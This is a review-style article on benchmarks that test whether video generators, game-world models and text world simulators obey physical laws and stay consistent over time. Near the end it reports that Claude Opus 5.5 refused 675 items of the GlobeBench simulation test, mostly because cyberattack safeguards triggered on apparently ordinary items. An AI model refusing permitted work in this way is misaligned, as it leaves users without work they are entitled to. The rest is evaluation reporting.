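Scores on the corrected benchmark are not directly comparable with the old ones. Grok Imagine Video scored highest of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested, with 34.8. By mid-September, the model presented in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) ranked first among 17 models with 45.5. In November, *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino et al., 2026) listed the large version of FLUX 3 at 51.1 and Odyssey 3 Pro at 50.0. Both reached 54.7 when an automatic procedure chose one of eight videos generated for each scene. The best models therefore score about half as high as a second take would.

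O'Mahony and colleagues' own system scored 55.0, and most of its physics came from outside the video generator. A language model predicts how the scene should develop over five seconds. It prompts an image editor to draw each important moment, checks the picture and assigns it a time. Wan 2.2, which scores 32.2 on its own, then generates the frames between these pictures.

O'Mahony and colleagues did not retrain the generator, so the extra 23 points come from the scaffold. The whole system may still contain more knowledge than before, because it now includes a language model. Some of the gain could also come from K2V holding the picture still once the scene is at rest in the plan. This is correct if the real objects have stopped, but it can also raise the score under a method that rewards stillness.

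### Asking experts to find the errors

People can judge a generated video without a reference film and can accept an outcome that differs from the recorded one. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) took 2,486 real clips with a clear physical process, such as melting ice or someone cutting food. They gave each clip's first frame and a caption to five generators (Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and Veo 3.1 Fast), which produced 12,718 videos. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees looked for physical errors. Two examined each video independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

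They found at least one error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person videos, which show kitchen work as the cook sees it. In one video, a block of ice grew as it melted.

The models ranked differently in third-person and first-person video. Kling 2.5 had the fewest faulty third-person videos (73.8%), but 96.4% of its first-person videos had an error. Wan 2.2 had the fewest faulty first-person videos (83.5%), but 90.3% of its third-person videos had an error. Camera and hand movements make first-person video harder to generate, but that alone wouldn't reverse the ranking. Some of what these models have learned about objects seems tied to the kind of footage.

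The headline figures are strict because they count a video as faulty if it has even one error. Third-person videos averaged 1.28 errors and first-person videos averaged 1.56. The scenes were also chosen to be physically demanding. The experts marked only generated videos, so the study doesn't show how often they would have mistakenly marked errors in real ones.

A second study did include real clips, which sixteen untrained viewers saw mixed with generated clips that the researchers knew contained clear errors. The viewers rated real clips as realistic more often than generated ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points in third person and 48 to 62 in first person, depending on the video model. For the best AI judges, the differences were only 19 and 10 points. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the errors in 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the first-person ones. A judge model may therefore give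 a high physics rating only because it failed to detect errors.

### Prompts that ask for impossible physics

A model can get gravity right by imitating its training footage, in which nearly every dropped object falls. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes prompts that break the laws of physics, such as one for a glass of wine in which the wine has reversed gravity. Imitation would tend to produce an ordinary glass of wine. To follow the prompt, a model has to reverse gravity for the wine while the glass and table behave normally, which should be easier if it represents gravity separately from how things usually look.

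These prompts make up 105 of the benchmark's 1,050. The rest describe possible events, from simple motion to people keeping their balance. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 each generated a video for every prompt. Three paid annotators checked each video for the right objects and event, and for the physical effects the researchers had listed in advance.

Pika 2.0 did best overall, with 26.2% of its videos passing both checks. On the impossible prompts, no model passed more than 4.2% of the time, and three never passed. For the wine prompt, Kling 1.6 produced a still picture of a normal glass. When prompted for raindrops returning to the clouds, CogVideoX 1.5 produced ordinary rain. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models imitate their training data more than they understand physics.

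Unusual prompts are also harder to follow for reasons unrelated to physics. Averaged over the twelve models, 38% of videos for basic physics prompts showed the right objects and event, compared with 10% for impossible prompts. But this doesn't explain the whole drop, because even among the videos that showed the right objects and event, the physics was right in about 51% for basic prompts and only about 17% for impossible ones. The 17% figure is based on roughly 120 videos, but the difference is large.

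A model could still have learned how gravity works but be unable to apply this to a strange request, since its training rewarded realistic footage. The twelve models are also old by now, so their failures don't show how the generators of late 2026 would perform.

### How much a realistic look proves

Models that generate better-looking videos sometimes leave out difficult motion instead of getting the physics right. Gu and colleagues examined 50 failed videos from each model and counted those in which the expected movement was missing or minimal. The share was 34% for Pika and 28% for Wanx 2.1, but only 4% for Open-Sora and LTX-Video, whose pictures were much rougher. A nearly frozen scene can look excellent but gives no evidence of what the model has learned about physics. Visual style can also mislead an AI judge. The benchmark's judge ranked Kling above Sora, while human annotators ranked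 Sora higher, and Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to Kling's cinematic style.

Larger models did slightly better on this benchmark, which is consistent with OpenAI's argument about scale. But doubling the size of Nvidia's Cosmos model raised its pass rate only from 17.8% to 18.4%. Realism is at best weak evidence of physical knowledge, because a model can make convincing videos by reproducing familiar scenes or leaving out the hard part.

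The tests also cover very short horizons. Physics-IQ scores 5 seconds of video, PhyWorldBench clips last 2 to 8 seconds, and the untrained viewers in Physion-Eval saw clips of 4 to 8 seconds. A model can often keep a whole clip that short in its input, so it hardly needs to remember anything that has gone out of view, and drift has little time to build up. A good score on these tests would not show that a model could keep a world consistent for several minutes.

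## Whether generated motion obeys physical laws when the scene is changed

A clip of one block sliding down a ramp can look right at almost any speed, because the viewer doesn't know how rough the ramp is. The viewer can check more when a second, heavier block slides down a ramp and the ramps and surfaces match. Both blocks should then reach the bottom together, since a sliding block's acceleration doesn't depend on its mass. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) shows a convincing generated clip of a single block, and another in which two such blocks arrive at different times.

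A smooth video can get cause and effect wrong without any visible flaw. An intervention, which changes one factor and keeps everything else the same, can expose the error. A generator can fail by ignoring a change that matters, such as weaker gravity, or by reacting to one that doesn't, such as a heavier block.

### Imitating the nearest training case

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch, so they knew which situations the models had not seen. The simulated training clips showed coloured balls moving at constant speed, falling in an arc or colliding. Each model then received the first three frames of a new clip, enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest.

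The models did almost perfectly when the sizes and speeds lay within the training range. For motion at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training clips had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring software alone produced on the true videos. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A smaller model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

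To see what the models were doing instead, the researchers trained one on fast balls and tested it on slow ones. It sped the slow balls up towards the speeds in its training set. When the training set also included mirror images of the clips, some slow balls reversed direction immediately after the three given frames. The model had apparently matched these balls to the most similar training clips, which showed balls moving the opposite way.

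In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls. In general, the models matched scenes by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

The models did better in new situations that lay between familiar ones. When only a narrow band of speeds was missing from the middle of the training range, the model predicted motion at those speeds correctly in most test clips. The models also learned to handle new combinations of familiar objects. In a harder simulation, four objects drawn from eight possible types fell and collided. A model trained on 6 combinations produced physically abnormal videos in 67% of its tests on unseen combinations, compared with 10% for a model trained on 60. The second model also had ten times as many training videos, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that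 of quantity.

As in the orbit study, near-perfect prediction didn't require learning the general law. But these were small models trained only on simple shapes. Commercial generators are trained on so much footage that most everyday scenes probably fall within the range of their training data, so later researchers had to find other ways to test them.

### Ratios that need no reference film

Physics-IQ compares a generated video with a filmed outcome. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQ2QBench*, get the right answer from the physical law itself. A ball released from rest falls a distance *s* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the strength of gravity and *t* is the time since release. Dividing the distances at two moments gives

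*s*(t₂) / *s*(t₁) = (t₂ / t₁)²

Gravity cancels out, and so do the frame rate and the number of pixels per metre. If the ball has fallen 50 pixels after 10 frames, it should have fallen 200 pixels after 20. Two pendulums in the same scene give a similar test. Their periods *T*, the times for one full swing, depend on their lengths *ℓ*:

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = √(*ℓ*₁ / *ℓ*₂)

A pendulum four times as long should therefore take twice as long to swing, on any planet and at any camera distance.

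This works only if the objects don't move towards or away from the camera. In one example, a ball that drifts away makes a true ratio of 4 look like 3.67. The researchers correct for this with depth estimates, which reduced the error in relative depth from 12.5% to 4.6% on motion-capture recordings.

The benchmark has 594 starting images and prompts for 23 tasks, from falling balls to light rays and heat. Some tests are qualitative, such as checking whether a ball released from higher up lands later. Others compare a measured ratio with the predicted one, and the score is the smaller ratio divided by the larger. In one clip of a sliding block, the measured ratio was 31.2% too low, which gives a score of 0.69.

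Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, and MiniMax-H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, did best of the eight generators. Together they averaged 0.76 when the test followed one object over time and 0.67 when it compared two objects. All eight generators had lower average scores on comparisons between objects.

These two models also tend to make the objects in a scene behave too much alike. To measure this, Cui and colleagues calculated how much of the predicted contrast between objects remained in the video:

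*G* = |log *R*(observed)| / |log *R*(predicted)|

where *R* is the ratio between the two objects' responses. *G* is 1 if the size of the difference is right and 0 if the objects behave identically. It was below 1 in 77.2% of MiniMax-H3's videos and 73.7% of Seedance 2.5's, with medians of 0.168 and 0.330. For the two pendulums above, whose periods should differ by a factor of 2, these medians would mean factors of only about 1.12 and 1.26. Two pendulums swinging almost in step look perfectly orderly, so a viewer who rates coherence would have little reason to object.

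Sometimes an intervention had almost no effect. The optics tasks include changing the angle of a light ray and checking what happens to the reflected ray. On these tasks, the six open models scored 0.01 or less out of 1, while MiniMax-H3 scored 0.40 and Seedance 2.5 scored 0.50.

### Changing gravity, friction or speed

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated household scenes, such as a book sliding into a can, and changed gravity, friction or initial speed one at a time. They gave ten generators the first frame and a prompt that stated the values. To estimate the gravity in a generated video, they reran the scene in the simulator with many gravity values and picked the one that best fitted the motion. On correct simulated videos, this method recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%.

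When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², MiniMax-H3 produced motion that fitted 11.8 m/s², more than Earth's 9.8. It still had the lowest median gravity error of the ten models, at 73.5%. Changing the requested gravity had little effect on the generated motion. Within scenes, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 across the models, compared with 0.77 for the correct videos.

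A model may fail to use a stated gravitational acceleration even if it has learned how gravity works, because people rarely caption videos with that number. But such a model can't predict what would happen on the Moon, at least when the prompt gives gravity as a number.

The researchers also made 51 pairs of scenes in which changing one condition reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, while a slower book leaves it on the table. A model has to get both outcomes right to pass a pair. A model that always generates the same outcome gets half of the clips right but none of the pairs. PhysRVG, a model whose objects barely moved, scored close to 50% on individual outcomes and 0% on pairs.

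Near the point where the result flips, MiniMax-H3 got 67% to 70% of individual outcomes right. It got both outcomes right in only 23.1% or 18.7% of pairs, depending on the style of prompt, even though the prompts described what should happen. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 did best on pairs, with 30.7% and 42.1%. Tossing a coin for each outcome would get 25% of pairs right. When the prompts left out the outcome, no model got more than 12% of pairs right, which is far enough below 25% to suggest that the models often generated the same outcome regardless of the condition.

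A correct outcome didn't guarantee correct motion either. Li and colleagues had measurements of both outcome and gravity for 2,385 results. Of these, 929 had the right outcome but a large error in gravity, while only 48 had the wrong outcome but a small error in gravity.

Training on interventions reduced the errors. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller Wan2.2 model on 16 of their 20 types of interaction and tested it on the other four. Its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. Part of the problem is therefore a lack of suitable training data. But the four new types used familiar objects and the same range of values, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can extrapolate in the way Kang and colleagues tested.

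### Consistent clips with the wrong physics

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored temporal consistency and physics separately on the same videos. Eight generators each made four videos for each of 40 tasks, 1,280 in all. A judge model rated every video's consistency from 0 to 100, and software measured quantities such as angles, swing periods and water levels. Consistency makes up 15% of the final score and physics 85%, but the physics score counts only if the consistency rating is at least 80.

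Every free-fall clip passed the consistency check, but they averaged only 26.61 out of 100 overall. Consistency accounted for 12 to 15 of those points, so their average physics score must have been about 14 to 17 out of 100. This is unusually direct evidence that a clip can be consistent without obeying the relevant law.

A model can do well on a physics task and fail when one factor changes, as two tasks with melting ice show. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level should fall once the stone sinks, because a sunken stone displaces less water than is needed to keep it afloat. Seedance 2.5 scored 95.61 for plain ice, but all eight models received no physics points for ice with a stone. A model that never moved the waterline would do well on plain ice even with no grasp of buoyancy, but the scores alone don't establish that Seedance 2.5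 did this.

Some tasks were easy for all eight models. For example, each scored above 93 on liquid in connected tubes, which should settle at the same height in every tube. A still arrangement is probably easier to generate correctly than the timing of a fall.

Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 simple animations that obeyed physical laws, and the physics scores averaged 97.53. On pairs of generated clips, which are messier, the software's judgment matched a human rater's 51.6% of the time on which clip was more physically correct, or that the two were tied. Two human raters agreed 56.6% of the time, so human judgment isn't a very precise standard for this.

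*Principia* uses pairs of objects in the same video, such as the blocks in the opening example. Thozhiyoor and colleagues filmed real experiments on eight phenomena, took the first frames, and edited some to vary the background, which gave 529 scenes. For most phenomena, they compare two quantities *a* and *b* that should be equal:

score = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (|*a*| + |*b*|)

If the blocks should arrive together but take 2 and 3 seconds, the score is 0.8. None of the six generators averaged more than 0.42, although all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality. A score of 0.42 on a single comparison would mean that one quantity was nearly four times the other. The researchers removed videos without the basic expected motion, but they didn't automatically separate missing or badly deformed objects from true violations of physical laws. Some low scores may come from these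 visual defects.

They also tested whether vision-language models, which take in video and answer in text, could notice violations of physical laws. The test mixed real clips with simulations, some of which were designed to break those laws. Gemini 3 Flash did best, judging 67% of the clips correctly (66.1% in the detailed results). The other three models were right 50% to 55% of the time, close to chance. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 90% of the spring clips but only 47% of those with rolling cylinders.

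Newer judges can do much better on simpler questions. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol matched the reference score exactly on 95.3% of videos when it only had to judge qualitative relations, such as which of two events came first. Neither result suggests that a general judgment of plausibility can replace measurement when the error is in the timing or size of an effect.

### Reproducing the odds

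Some scenes have no single correct outcome. If a model always makes a tossed coin land on heads, each video can be plausible even though the model has the wrong probabilities for a coin toss. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) therefore generated the same scene 50 times in *PAWBench* and compared the mix of outcomes with the correct mix. The mix matters for planning because a sensible decision depends on how likely each outcome is.

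In 25 of the 50 scenes, such as coin tosses and spinning wheels, the researchers could work out the correct probabilities. They measured each model's error by adding up the differences between the generated and correct probabilities, halving the sum and multiplying by 100. For a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, this gives

½ (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) × 100 = 20

The eleven generators had an average error of 31.2. A perfect model would still average about 8.3, because a limited number of tosses rarely splits evenly. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super came closest to the correct probabilities, with an error of 20.5.

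For the other 25 scenes, such as rolling a bowling ball, the researchers could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. On average, the models produced between 42% and 72% of those outcomes. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, identified the outcomes. Its answers matched those of human viewers on 81.3% of the videos for which both were clear, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

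Pu and colleagues also changed the scenes. A pencil balanced upright should fall left or right equally often, while one that leans left should always fall left. In Wan2.2's videos, the upright pencil fell left in 16 of the 49 with a readable outcome (33%), and the leaning pencil fell left in 27 of 46 (59%). Tilting the pencil made it fall left more often, as it should, but it still fell right in 19 videos.

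Several models made the opposite error in a scene where a ball falls past a peg. When the researchers added a sign suggesting an outcome, these models changed how often the ball went each way, even though the sign couldn't affect it.

The researchers then fine-tuned five copies of Wan2.2 on pencil videos, varying the share of pencils that fell left. When 80% fell left in training, the upright pencil fell left in 48 of 49 readable videos, and the leaning pencil fell left every time. When 20% fell left in training, the leaning pencil fell left and right equally often. No copy got both scenes right. The copies learned how often pencils fell left overall, but not how that should depend on the tilt. This may help explain why generators favour some outcomes, although nobody outside the companies that make them knows how often each outcome appears in the training footage.

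### Which models do best, and whether newer ones improve

The table compares four models that appear in several of these tests. The first score column averages agreement between two objects across the six areas of physics in *PhysQ2QBench*. A dash means the researchers didn't test that version.

| Model | Agreement between objects, 0–1 (Cui and colleagues) | Overall score, 0–100 (Gao and colleagues) | Outcome pairs correct (Li and colleagues) | Error in probabilities, lower is better (Pu and colleagues) |
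|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.69 | 57.8 | – | – |
| MiniMax-H3 | 0.65 | 54.9 | 19–23% | 24.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 0.53 | 42.5 | – | 20.5 |
| Wan2.2 (14B) | 0.49 | 35.7 | 31–42% | 26.3 |

Seedance 2.5 leads both tests of measured physical laws, with MiniMax-H3 close behind. But Wan2.2 beats MiniMax-H3 on outcome pairs, and Cosmos 3 Super has the most accurate probabilities. A single ranking of the models by physics knowledge would hide these differences.

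Larger models do better overall, but not on every test. Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that the overall score rose from 0.205 for the small version of Wan2.2 to 0.419 for the large one, and from 0.148 to 0.199 for Cosmos 2.5. Both larger versions did slightly worse than the smaller ones on collisions that test momentum. Despite the higher overall scores, the researchers concluded that larger models weren't more physically consistent.

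Newer versions of Cosmos have improved most clearly on ordinary motion. Over four generations, agreement between objects in the motion and energy tasks of *PhysQ2QBench* rose from 0.32 to 0.45, 0.48 and 0.57. The first three models all have 14 billion parameters, so size can't explain the early gains. In optics, the same measure rose only from 0.35 to 0.40, and in fluids, the score for responding correctly to a changed condition fell from 0.51 to 0.25.

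The *PAWBench* results are less encouraging. Wan2.7 had the same average error in its probabilities as Wan2.2 (26.3), and Lightricks's LTX-2.5 had almost the same error as LTX-2.3 (30.2 and 30.1). The share of known-odds scenes in which the models produced enough readable outcomes rose from 64% to 92% for Wan and from 24% to 60% for LTX. But in the scenes with unknown odds, the share of possible outcomes they produced fell from 63% to 50% for Wan and from 72% to 57% for LTX. These averages leave out scenes with too few readable outcomes, so they don't compare the same set of scenes. Within that limit, the newer models got better at completing an action clearly, but no better at matching the odds.

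## How long generated game worlds stay consistent

A player in a generated game world can walk away from a house, spend half a minute elsewhere and come back, so the world has to stay consistent for much longer than the clips in most physics tests last.

### Genie 4 and its Gemini helpers

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest world generator on 27 October. The player steers with a keyboard and mouse and can type changes during play, such as new weather or an extra character.

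Sources differ on how long a Genie 4 session can last. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge for a two-minute limit, twice that of the public version of Genie 3. But Google has since raised Genie 3's limit from 60 seconds to 3 minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). The older model now allows longer sessions than the newer one, so the session limit is a poor guide to how long a world stays consistent.

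Reports of how long Genie 3's worlds stay consistent conflict. When the model came out, The Decoder reported that its worlds stayed consistent for "multiple minutes". According to TechSpot, Google said at a developers' conference in 2026 that worlds from that first release stayed consistent for only a few seconds, and those from the improved version for around a minute. Both reports can be right only if "consistent" meant different things in each.

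Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift in Genie 4. The drift becomes more noticeable as the session gets longer, after several complicated edits, or when the player moves around the scene, all of which give the model more to keep track of.

The demonstration clips on the page are shortened recordings, so they don't show how often this happens. Popular AI collected viewers' reports of errors besides the changing tower. A second castle appears during a dragon flight as the camera moves, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet even though the prompt specified a driver without one. Viewers spotted these errors by eye, so they illustrate the kinds of error but don't give a rate.

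Genie 4 also uses other models. Google DeepMind says Gemini Omni grounds the simulation's look and behaviour in the real world, while other Gemini models do reasoning that helps keep the simulation coherent. According to Popular AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames as they arrive, plans the next steps and checks whether they happened. In an example from 凤凰网, a stove catches fire, and then smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and people should react.

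In such a scene, the language model may infer that the sprinklers should start, while the video model only has to draw them. This differs from the earlier description in Google's *Ask a Techspert*, where staff said that Genie simulates events such as rain or spilled water end to end, with no game engine. Genie 4 still has no conventional game engine, but it now has a second system with its own knowledge of which events usually follow others.

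This makes it hard to tell which component keeps a session coherent. I suspect Gemini contributes more to the order of events, and the video model more to whether a tower keeps its shape. Running the same worlds with and without Gemini would test this, but the product page doesn't include that comparison. This matters because outside help can raise a score without improving the video generator, as it did in O'Mahony and colleagues' K2V.

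### Sending an agent through ten worlds

*Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access on 18 November for subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan. Systematic tests, however, mostly use models that researchers can run and modify. *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these.

Earlier benchmarks usually fixed the camera's path in advance. In WorldProbe, an AI agent chooses the path as the world is generated, so it can turn into a corridor that didn't exist when the test began. At each step, the agent receives its task and a few recent frames and picks a move from a short list. The world model then generates the next chunk of video. The agent's language model, Qwen3.6-27B, is not very good at judging space, so separate programs track the target and estimate the distance to obstacles.

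The 164 test cases belong to four tasks, each starting from a single picture:

- In the approach task, the agent walks up to a partly visible object while avoiding what surrounds it. The model has to complete the object without contradicting the part already in view. This lasts up to 60 seconds.
- In the traversal task, it follows a road, path or corridor with no set endpoint for up to 120 seconds.
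- In the inspection task, it looks at one place from several sides for up to 90 seconds.
- In the exploration task, it keeps turning towards new areas for up to 180 seconds, and the model has to fit them together into one environment.

Most rollouts were far shorter than 180 seconds. They averaged between 40 and 60 seconds, depending on the model, and only 9% to 27% lasted more than a minute. The agent can continue for longer if the generated world lasts. In one extra run, it explored a world generated by DreamX-World for 368 seconds and made 491 moves.

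The researchers removed rollouts that were too short or had severe visual or camera errors. The pass rate ranged from 49% for LingBot-World to 90% for AlayaWorld. The scores therefore cover only the rollouts that passed, and probably overstate the performance of the models that failed most often.

### How WorldProbe scores memory and evolution

Two of the four scores are based on single frames, so they don't depend on whether a frame agrees with the one before it. One uses three standard image-quality programs to rate how good the picture looks. The other uses a vision-language model to rate the picture's content, based on whether the objects are intact, whether they fit together in space and how rich the scene is.

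The memory score compares views of the same place at different times. Finding these views is difficult because the agent rarely returns to exactly the same spot, and the model may not have moved the camera as commanded. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the camera's path from the generated frames with a program. They then select up to five places at least 3 metres apart. For each place, they collect up to eight frames from within 3 metres and 30 degrees of each other, with at least 8 seconds between any two. A vision-language model compares the frames and rates the consistency of the scene, layout, objects and textures from 0 to 10.

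On average, only about two places per rollout had enough suitable frames. The method is also partly circular, because the program estimates the camera's path from the same frames whose consistency is in question. If a room has turned into a different room, the program may not detect that the camera has returned to the same place.

For the evolution score, the vision-language model receives frames from the whole rollout and a summary of the camera commands. It rates how the objects and the scene develop, whether the physics is plausible, and whether the agent's actions have the right results. The agent only moves the camera and never, for example, knocks over a vase or lights a candle, so the causality rating provides little evidence of whether the model being tested could predict the effects of such actions.

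### Good pictures of a failing world

The table gives the results for all ten models. The first two columns show the average change per minute as a percentage of the full scale, and the last two show scores out of 10.

| Model | Image quality, change per minute | Content, change per minute | Memory | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlayaWorld | −16% | −56% | 6.53 | 4.41 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | +5% | −31% | 6.31 | 3.29 |
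| LingBot-World v2 | −6% | −9% | 5.92 | 4.24 |
| DreamX-World | −19% | −11% | 5.87 | 5.17 |
| SANA-WM | −20% | −32% | 5.62 | 4.06 |
| WorldPlay (HY) | −20% | −43% | 5.37 | 3.57 |
| ABot-World | −33% | −39% | 5.20 | 3.90 |
| WorldPlay (Wan) | −17% | −55% | 4.16 | 2.51 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | −5% | −37% | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| LingBot-World | −14% | −16% | 3.78 | 3.77 |

Content scores fell faster than image quality scores in every model except DreamX-World. Averaged over the ten models, image quality fell by about 14% of its scale per minute and content by about 33%. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and only 327 rollouts had complete scores, but the pattern is clear enough in Matrix-Game 3.0, where the images got slightly better over time while the objects in them became less coherent.

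Newer models generally stay consistent for longer. Rollouts from earlier models often look fine for a while and then collapse, with both scores dropping close to zero. Rollouts from newer ones still get worse, but usually level off at a quality a player could accept.

Long rollouts also contain errors that are visible only when frames are compared. When the camera returns to a place after a short absence or a small change of angle, the models often keep the general layout. When it returns after a long absence or from a new direction, they often generate a view that contradicts the earlier one, and sometimes an entirely different scene. Wang and colleagues compare the models to "local re-renderers" without a lasting memory of the whole space.

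They describe the milder cases as keeping the layout but losing the texture. Their own ratings don't fit this very well, because texture scored higher than layout for all ten models. LingBot-World, for instance, averaged 4.37 on texture and 3.22 on layout.

Objects can also split, vanish, duplicate or turn into something else while the player explores. Another common error is to confuse the camera's motion with motion in the world. When a player steps left, a nearby chair should shift right in the picture but stay in place in the room. In some rollouts, fixed objects move or change shape along with the camera. Each frame may look fine, but the sequence implies that the player's step moved the chair, which is an error of cause and effect as well as appearance.

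### Remembering a place and continuing it correctly

Memory and evolution are partly separate abilities in these results. The two scores correlate at 0.51 across the ten models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be anything from weakly negative to strongly positive. Replacing the evolution score with its causality rating alone gives a similar correlation, 0.60.

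Matrix-Game 3.0 is the clearest exception, ranking second on memory (6.31) and second to last on evolution (3.29). Without it, the correlation rises to 0.68, so much of the apparent separation between memory and evolution scores depends on one model.

Three model families appear twice in the table, which allows a slightly fairer comparison. From Matrix-Game 2.0 to 3.0, memory rose by 2.30 points and evolution fell by 0.27. From the first LingBot-World to the second, memory rose by 2.14 and evolution by 0.47. The HY version of WorldPlay beat the Wan version by 1.21 on memory and 1.06 on evolution. Memory scores differed more than evolution scores in all three families, but these are not controlled experiments, since the versions may differ in more than one way.

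The evolution score doesn't seem to be just a measure of image quality. The two correlate at −0.56, and DreamX-World, which did best on evolution, had the second-lowest image quality. The evolution score's correlation with single-frame content is about 0.63. That may be because models that keep objects intact are also better at developing them, or because a vision-language model supplied both ratings and overrated the same models on both.

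The main reason for caution here is that the ratings come from a judge model. The paper's main text reports no comparison with human ratings, and Zhang and colleagues found that a leading judge model missed the physical errors in most of the faulty clips. A room that has turned into a different room is probably easier to spot than faulty physics, so I would trust the memory scores more than the evolution scores. I wouldn't use either to separate models a few tenths of a point apart.

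### Stored frames and 3D maps

Developers have found ways to improve a model's memory of places without teaching it anything about how the world works. Oasis, an early generator of a Minecraft-like world, needed such improvements. Willison (2024) noted that whenever a player looked straight up or down, the model lost the player's location and generated a new world. The recent frames then showed little but sky or ground. Genie 2, from the same period, could remember some places that had gone out of view, and Genie 3 uses details from up to a minute earlier.

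One remedy is to save earlier frames, often with the camera's position and direction. When the player turns back, the software finds the saved frames that overlap most with the new view and adds them to the model's input. The model can then copy the tower from those frames instead of generating it without a reference.

Another is to build a map in three dimensions. A program estimates how far away each point in a frame is and places those points in a common space. To prepare for a new view, it projects them back onto a flat picture using

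*x* = *f* · *X* / *Z*

where *X* is how far a point lies to the right of the camera, *Z* is how far ahead it is, *f* is the focal length in pixels, and *x* is the point's distance from the centre of the picture. Suppose *f* is 500 and a tower stands 10 metres to the right and 100 metres ahead. It appears 50 pixels right of centre. If the player walks 50 metres forward, it should appear 100 pixels right of centre. The projection gives the video model a rough sketch with the tower in the correct place, and the model fills in the rest.

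The formula works equally well for a tower, a tree or a cloud of random dots. It contains no information about what holds a tower up or what would happen if someone dug out the ground beneath it.

Stored views can even work against causal consistency. If a burning candle was tall when the player left the room, a saved frame will show a tall candle when the player returns an hour later. The model has to predict that the candle has burned down and depart from the saved frame. Something like this may explain the low evolution score of Matrix-Game 3.0, which has a long-horizon memory, though the WorldProbe ratings can't establish the reason. This explanation would fit the *WorldMemBench* results on events out of sight.

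A map also depends on the frames used to build it. WorldProbe built rough 3D maps to keep its agent from walking into walls, but limited each map to a single chunk of video. Joining the chunks into one large map would have taken a lot of computation, and the result could have contradicted the model's current frames. If the model has generated a room in two incompatible ways, the map can't be used to determine which one is right.

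### Checking the state in text games

Text games don't require a model to draw the world. The game describes a place in words, the player types a command, and the game replies with the result. A language model can replace the game. In the cooking game used by *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026), the model receives the game's history and a command, such as to cook a red onion on the stove. It should reply that the player has fried the onion and that the score has gone up by one point. The original game is a program, so researchers can give it the same command and compare its reply with the model's.

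*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) concluded that GPT-4, then a leading model, was not yet reliable in that role. Later work has paid more attention to what counts as a correct answer. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) criticises the common practice of scoring a model's replies by exact match or by how many words they share with the true reply, because neither shows whether a player would make the same decision next. "The chest is locked" and "the chest is unlocked" share almost all their words, but only the first gives the player a reason to look for a key.

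The text a player sees also leaves out part of the game's state. *From Word to World* (2025) gives the example of a closed drawer whose contents the game never mentions. When the player opens it, even a model that understands drawers perfectly can only guess what is inside. For a test to be fair, the history has to contain the answer.

Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, checked for this when they built a test of 1,632 items. Of these, 334 are games, and the rest cover code, business software, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item has a history and one final action. The researchers ran the action in the real program to get the correct result, and a model passes only if it gets that result right.

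GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, passing 49.57% of the items. Grok 4.6 was second with 28.13%. The average was higher for games (27.8%) than for any other domain. Two models built specifically to simulate environments in text came 15th and 19th.

Saban and colleagues recorded how far back in the history the deciding event occurred and how far the effects of the final action spread. In a game, reading a sign changes nothing, taking a key changes the key, and pulling a lever might open a gate across the castle that the player's command didn't mention. Across all domains, models passed an average of 43.49% of items when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when it changed something it didn't name. About half of the failed answers contained at least one wrong value, so the failures weren't mostly problems of wording or format.

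This looks similar to the video result, in which keeping a scene the same is easier than changing it correctly. But we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the difficulty of tracking causes and how much from memory, because 952 of the 977 items with spreading effects also depended on an event more than 40 turns back. On those 952 items, GPT-6 Astra passed 33.5%, while the median for the other 19 models was 2.2%.

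Refusals lowered some of the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 675 items, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and each refusal counted as a failure. It passed 26.35% of all items but about 45% of those it answered, though these may have been easier than the ones it refused. A judge model checked answers that a program couldn't settle, such as those that described a game's outcome in different words. On 130 borderline answers, the judge's verdicts matched the researchers' provisional ones 79.2% of the time.

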